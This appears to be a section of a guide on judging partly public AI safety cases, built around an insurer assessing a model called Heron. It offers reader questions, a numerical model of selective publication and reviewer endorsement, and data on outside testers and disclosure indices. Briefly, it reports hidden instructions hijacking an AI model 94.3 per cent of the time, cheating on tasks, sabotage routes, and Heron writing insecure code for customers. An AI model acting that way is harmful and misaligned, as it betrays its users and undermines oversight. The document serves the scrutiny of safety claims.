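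How much a developer needs to trust a lesson also depends on how it will use the lesson. It can reasonably act on an unproven warning if the precaution takes little effort, since a false warning would waste only that effort. But it should not cite an unproven reassurance in its own safety case. The claim "our partner found that this kind of monitor works well", for example, may be based on a different model facing weaker attackers, and a developer that relies on it may skip the test that would have exposed a failure.

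## Judging a case that is only partly public

An insurer that covers companies against cyberattacks wants to know whether Heron will lead to more claims. It has the public sketch and one sentence from the two academics who read the restricted data: "The data on earlier models are consistent with the 12-month safety margin." It can't see the data, the private task files or the transcript of the solved task.

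### Six questions for the reader

The insurer should ask these questions in order, because each answer narrows what the next one has to cover.

1. What does the developer claim? Heron's developer makes a claim only about unskilled attackers, and only for 12 months. If professional criminals cause most of the insurer's losses, the sketch is of little use to it, however good the evidence is.
2. Which claims rest on evidence that the reader can't see? The result of 1 task in 40 is public, but the difficulty of the tasks depends on restricted files, and the 12-month limit depends on restricted data.
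3. Who saw that evidence? The academics read the data behind the margin but not the task files. Their sentence therefore doesn't support the claim that the tasks are as hard as real attacks. Readers easily stretch an endorsement of one page over a whole document.
4. Who chose the reviewers, and who paid them? Payment by the developer is normal and doesn't disqualify anyone. It is more worrying if the fee depends on the verdict, or if the reviewer needs the developer's next contract to stay in business.
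5. What could the reviewers publish? If the developer had to approve their text, the absence of criticism says very little.
6. What would have happened to a bad result? The best answer is a promise, made before the review began, to publish the verdict whatever it turned out to be.

The wording of the statement also matters. Data that are "consistent with" a 12-month margin may be equally consistent with a six-month one. The academics would have told the insurer much more by writing that the data support a margin of at least 12 months, and that without those data they would reject the claim.

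A developer can answer all six questions without revealing any secret, except perhaps a reviewer's name. If it won't answer the last question, the reader should assume that it would have withheld a bad result.

### Selective publication in numbers

An invented example shows how much the last question matters. Suppose 800 of 1,000 sketches are sound, meaning that the full evidence supports the main claim. Developers have some idea which of their sketches are weak, so they publish 90 per cent of the sound ones and 40 per cent of the unsound ones. The published set then contains 720 sound sketches (0.9 × 800) and 80 unsound ones (0.4 × 200).

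A strict reviewer then examines every published sketch and endorses 95 per cent of the sound ones and 20 per cent of the unsound ones. A lenient reviewer also endorses 95 per cent of the sound ones, but 60 per cent of the unsound ones.

| Group | Sound | Unsound | Probability that a sketch is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sketches | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Published | 720 | 80 | 720 / 800 = 90% |
| Unpublished | 80 | 120 | 80 / 200 = 40% |
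| Published and endorsed by the strict reviewer | 684 | 16 | 684 / 700 = 97.7% |
| Published and endorsed by the lenient reviewer | 684 | 48 | 684 / 732 = 93.4% |

The calculation is shorter with odds. Before publication, the odds that a sketch is sound are 800 to 200, or 4 to 1. Publication multiplies them by 0.90 / 0.40 = 2.25, which gives 9 to 1. The strict reviewer's endorsement multiplies those 9 to 1 odds by 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75, which gives 42.75 to 1. The lenient reviewer's endorsement would instead multiply them by 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.58, which gives 14.25 to 1. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case used the same kind of ratio to weigh its test results. If a reviewer endorses 95 per cent of sound and unsound sketches alike, the multiplier is one and the endorsement doesn't change the odds.

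The lenient reviewer endorses 48 unsound sketches and the strict one endorses 16, even though the difference between 98 and 93 per cent looks small. Someone who will bear the losses from unsound sketches is exposed to three times as many with the lenient reviewer.

So far the reader has seen every verdict. Suppose now that only half of the published sketches, in the same mix, go to the strict reviewer, and that developers may keep rejections private. Of these 400 sketches, the reviewer endorses 350 and rejects 50. Only 18 of the rejected sketches, or 36 per cent, are sound, but readers can't tell the 50 rejected sketches from the 400 that nobody reviewed. They see 450 sketches without a statement, of which 378 are sound, and reasonably give each an 84 per cent probability of being sound.

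A developer could also approach several reviewers in turn and publish the first endorsement it gets. If it may ask three equally strict reviewers, and they make their mistakes independently, an unsound sketch passes with probability 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. An endorsed sketch is then only about 95 per cent likely to be sound, although each reviewer is as strict as before. Readers therefore need to know how many reviewers the developer asked, as well as who they were.

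### What the model leaves out

Nobody knows what share of real safety case sketches are sound, and the results depend heavily on that share. If only half are sound, a published sketch has a 69 per cent chance of being sound. With the strict reviewer this rises to 91 per cent, and with the lenient one to 78 per cent.

The model also assumes, probably too optimistically, that the reviewer is as likely to catch a flaw in a published sketch as in any other. A developer that notices a flaw will often hold the sketch back, so the unsound sketches it publishes tend to have flaws that nobody in the company saw. A reviewer working from the company's own documents may well miss them too. If the decisive evidence never reached the reviewer, the 20 per cent figure is much too low.

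"Sound" and "unsound" are also crude categories. Heron's developer could be right about the tasks and wrong about the margin, so the insurer should run this kind of estimate for each claim it relies on. A sketch can be unsound even when the system is safe, because the developer may have argued badly for a true conclusion.

### Reviewing an argument and building an independent assessment

When METR staff announced their review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, they distinguished it from a "holistic" third-party assessment. METR had criticised the evidence and argument that Anthropic set out. In that kind of third-party assessment, METR would have built its own case for how risky or safe the models were, perhaps starting from different ideas about how harm could happen.

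A reader can easily mistake a good review for an independent assessment. A reviewer of Heron's inability argument checks whether failure on the private tasks implies that Heron can't help a novice. An independent assessor might start by asking what could go wrong, and notice that Heron sometimes writes insecure code for honest customers. The reviewer could truthfully endorse the argument without considering the insecure code, which might cost the insurer far more than novices do.

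The METR staff also acknowledged that their practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. The strict reviewer's 20 per cent in the numerical example therefore applies to honest mistakes, and the figure for deliberate deception could be several times higher.

Independent assessors who test only publicly available systems can publish without anyone's permission, but they can't see what happens inside the company. Gray Swan, a safety start-up, launched a public tracker of 17 tests of AI agents in late 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It published a very bad result for Nvidia, its partner in developing 12 new benchmarks, which is some evidence of independence. Instructions hidden in the material that one of Nvidia's models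 processed took control of the model 94.3 per cent of the time. But OpenAI had used Gray Swan's platform to test GPT-5, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of cheating on tasks in the tracker. Nothing suggests favouritism, but it still matters who pays Gray Swan, as it does for other assessors.

It is better to have both a review and an assessment. If only a review exists, readers can do part of the assessment themselves by listing the harms they care about before reading the sketch, then checking which ones it covers.

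### How much developers disclose

Few developers have published anything like a safety case, but many have published frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. In December 2025, researchers scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33 per cent. Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored just over 50 per cent.

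Those scores partly reflect a deliberately high standard. They also measure written commitments, so a company with careful staff but a vague document scores badly, and a company could earn marks for a danger threshold set too high to catch anything. The organisation that produced the ratings disclosed that it had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The scores are still useful to a reader of a partly public sketch because they show which gaps are common. No company scored above 10 per cent for looking for unidentified kinds of risk, so the list of dangers in a typical sketch probably comes from the existing literature. None published estimates of how probable and how severe its modelled risks were.

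More recent ratings are mixed. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes its *AI Safety Index* twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, a panel of seven experts graded nine companies and gave Anthropic a B- for its safety framework, up from a C+ in December 2025. Meta rose from D+ to C-, while Google DeepMind fell from C+ to C. The institute observed that the leading companies had published fuller frameworks, but these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides.

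The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much companies tell the public about their main models. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 2023 average of 37. The researchers changed the criteria and added companies, including xAI, which scored 14, so these changes may explain part of the fall. IBM scored 95, which suggests that many of the others could disclose much more.

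### How free the evaluators are

Two indicators in the July index are directly relevant to a reviewer's statement. One records whether independent experts have checked a company's own tests for dangerous capabilities and its interpretation of the results. The entry is "Not Mentioned" for the flagship models of all nine companies.

This understates how much review happens, because the indicator covers only one model per company. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, but Opus 4.7 had become the flagship by the time the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. Even so, a review of one model does not mean that anyone has checked its successor.

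The other indicator covers outside testing before release. Four of the nine companies named testers for their flagship models:

| Company and model | Outside testers | Payment and other ties | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | AISI | Not specified | Testers may publish after company review and possible redaction; Anthropic also wrote its own summary |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | AISI, CAISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular | Offers payment to all, never dependent on results; lists only AISI, CAISI and METR as having no financial ties | Results from before release need approval; OpenAI has the final say on its system card |
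| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Pays testers; says payment does not depend on their conclusions | Google DeepMind writes the summary and has the final say |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Eight firms, including Apollo Research, SecureBio and Deloitte | Not specified | Not specified |

Z.ai replied that it had commissioned no such testing for its model. xAI gave no details in its system card, and the institute found no public mention of outside testing by DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral.

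In three of the four rows, most readers learn about an outside test from the company's own summary, and they can't tell whether the testers agree with it. Meta doesn't disclose its publication terms. After release, OpenAI lets evaluators publish freely about tests they run on the public model. OpenAI's outside tests ended only after broad internal deployment, so they could not have supported a decision to let employees use the model.

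Some companies had become more open since the previous edition and others less. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind had earlier described its testers without naming them, and Meta had mentioned none. Z.ai had reported tests with a Chinese state-affiliated academy, whose evaluators could publish without Z.ai's approval after the model was released. xAI had answered the institute's survey for the previous edition but not in 2026.

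The institute concedes that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are truthful. Its table also predates the wider publication rights Anthropic gave METR in October. Under Illinois's SB 315, large developers will have to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, and may not tie the auditor's payment to the outcome.

### Warning signs

Readers can find some problems from the public text alone. The easiest to spot is a broad claim with narrow evidence. If Heron's developer wrote "Heron is safe for professional use" but reported only tests of network attacks, the insurer could see the gap by comparing the claim with what was tested. Companies often overclaim in this way in a headline or press release, while the sketch makes a narrower claim.

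Unmarked gaps are harder to find, but comparing a document with its predecessor often reveals them. For example, developers sometimes run human uplift trials, in which people attempt a dangerous task with and without the model's help. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic ran such trials for Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7, and that OpenAI has not mentioned a randomised one since GPT-5. A developer may have good reasons to drop an expensive trial, but someone who reads only the newest document would not think to ask for them. Totals that don't add up, or a discussion of a result the document never reports, also suggest that something is missing.

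A reviewer's silence about whether any redactions were material can also be a warning. A statement that all redactions were "appropriate" doesn't settle this, so the reader should ask whether the reviewer had the right to comment on materiality.

If every published lesson favours the developer, the set becomes more suspicious as it grows. Suppose that 70 per cent of the lessons from an ordinary collaboration are favourable, and that the partners choose which to publish without regard to whether they are favourable. The chance that ten published lessons are all favourable is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. One or two favourable lessons would not show that the partners had published selectively. A developer that admits to weak points deserves more trust on the others. In its pilot report, for example, Anthropic examined nine routes by which a model's sabotage could lead to catastrophe, and rated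 its evidence against one of them, leaks meant to damage the company, as no better than moderate.

None of these signs proves that a developer is hiding something, since a small team may write a poor sketch about a safe system. The sensible response is to ask about the signs and give the affected claim no weight until the developer answers.

### The case for imperfect disclosure

Readers who treat every gap as a failure could discourage developers from publishing sound sketches. In the numerical example, publication is informative only because developers publish sound sketches more often than unsound ones. If harsh criticism of incomplete sketches led developers to publish only 40 per cent of the sound ones, the same rate as for the unsound, 320 sound and 80 unsound sketches would be public. A published sketch would then have an 80 per cent probability of being sound, the same as for all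 sketches, published or not. Readers would also have 400 fewer sound sketches to learn from.

In their post on Anthropic's policy, Williams and Freund thought it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. By the same reasoning, a developer that writes "we cannot show you this data, and our 12-month claim depends on it" serves its readers better than one that promises full transparency and then leaves out the section that relies on the data without saying so.

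A developer that discloses voluntarily can stop when disclosure becomes inconvenient. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes the July index as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable alternative in place. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to danger thresholds. A promise to publish the next review is therefore less reliable than a contract that gives the reviewer the right to publish it.

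Readers can encourage disclosure without lowering their standard of proof by judging the developer's openness separately from its claims. The insurer could publicly credit Heron's developer for reporting the failed first round of tests and the one solved task. But when it sets premiums, it should rely on the 12-month margin only if the academics were free to reject that margin in public.
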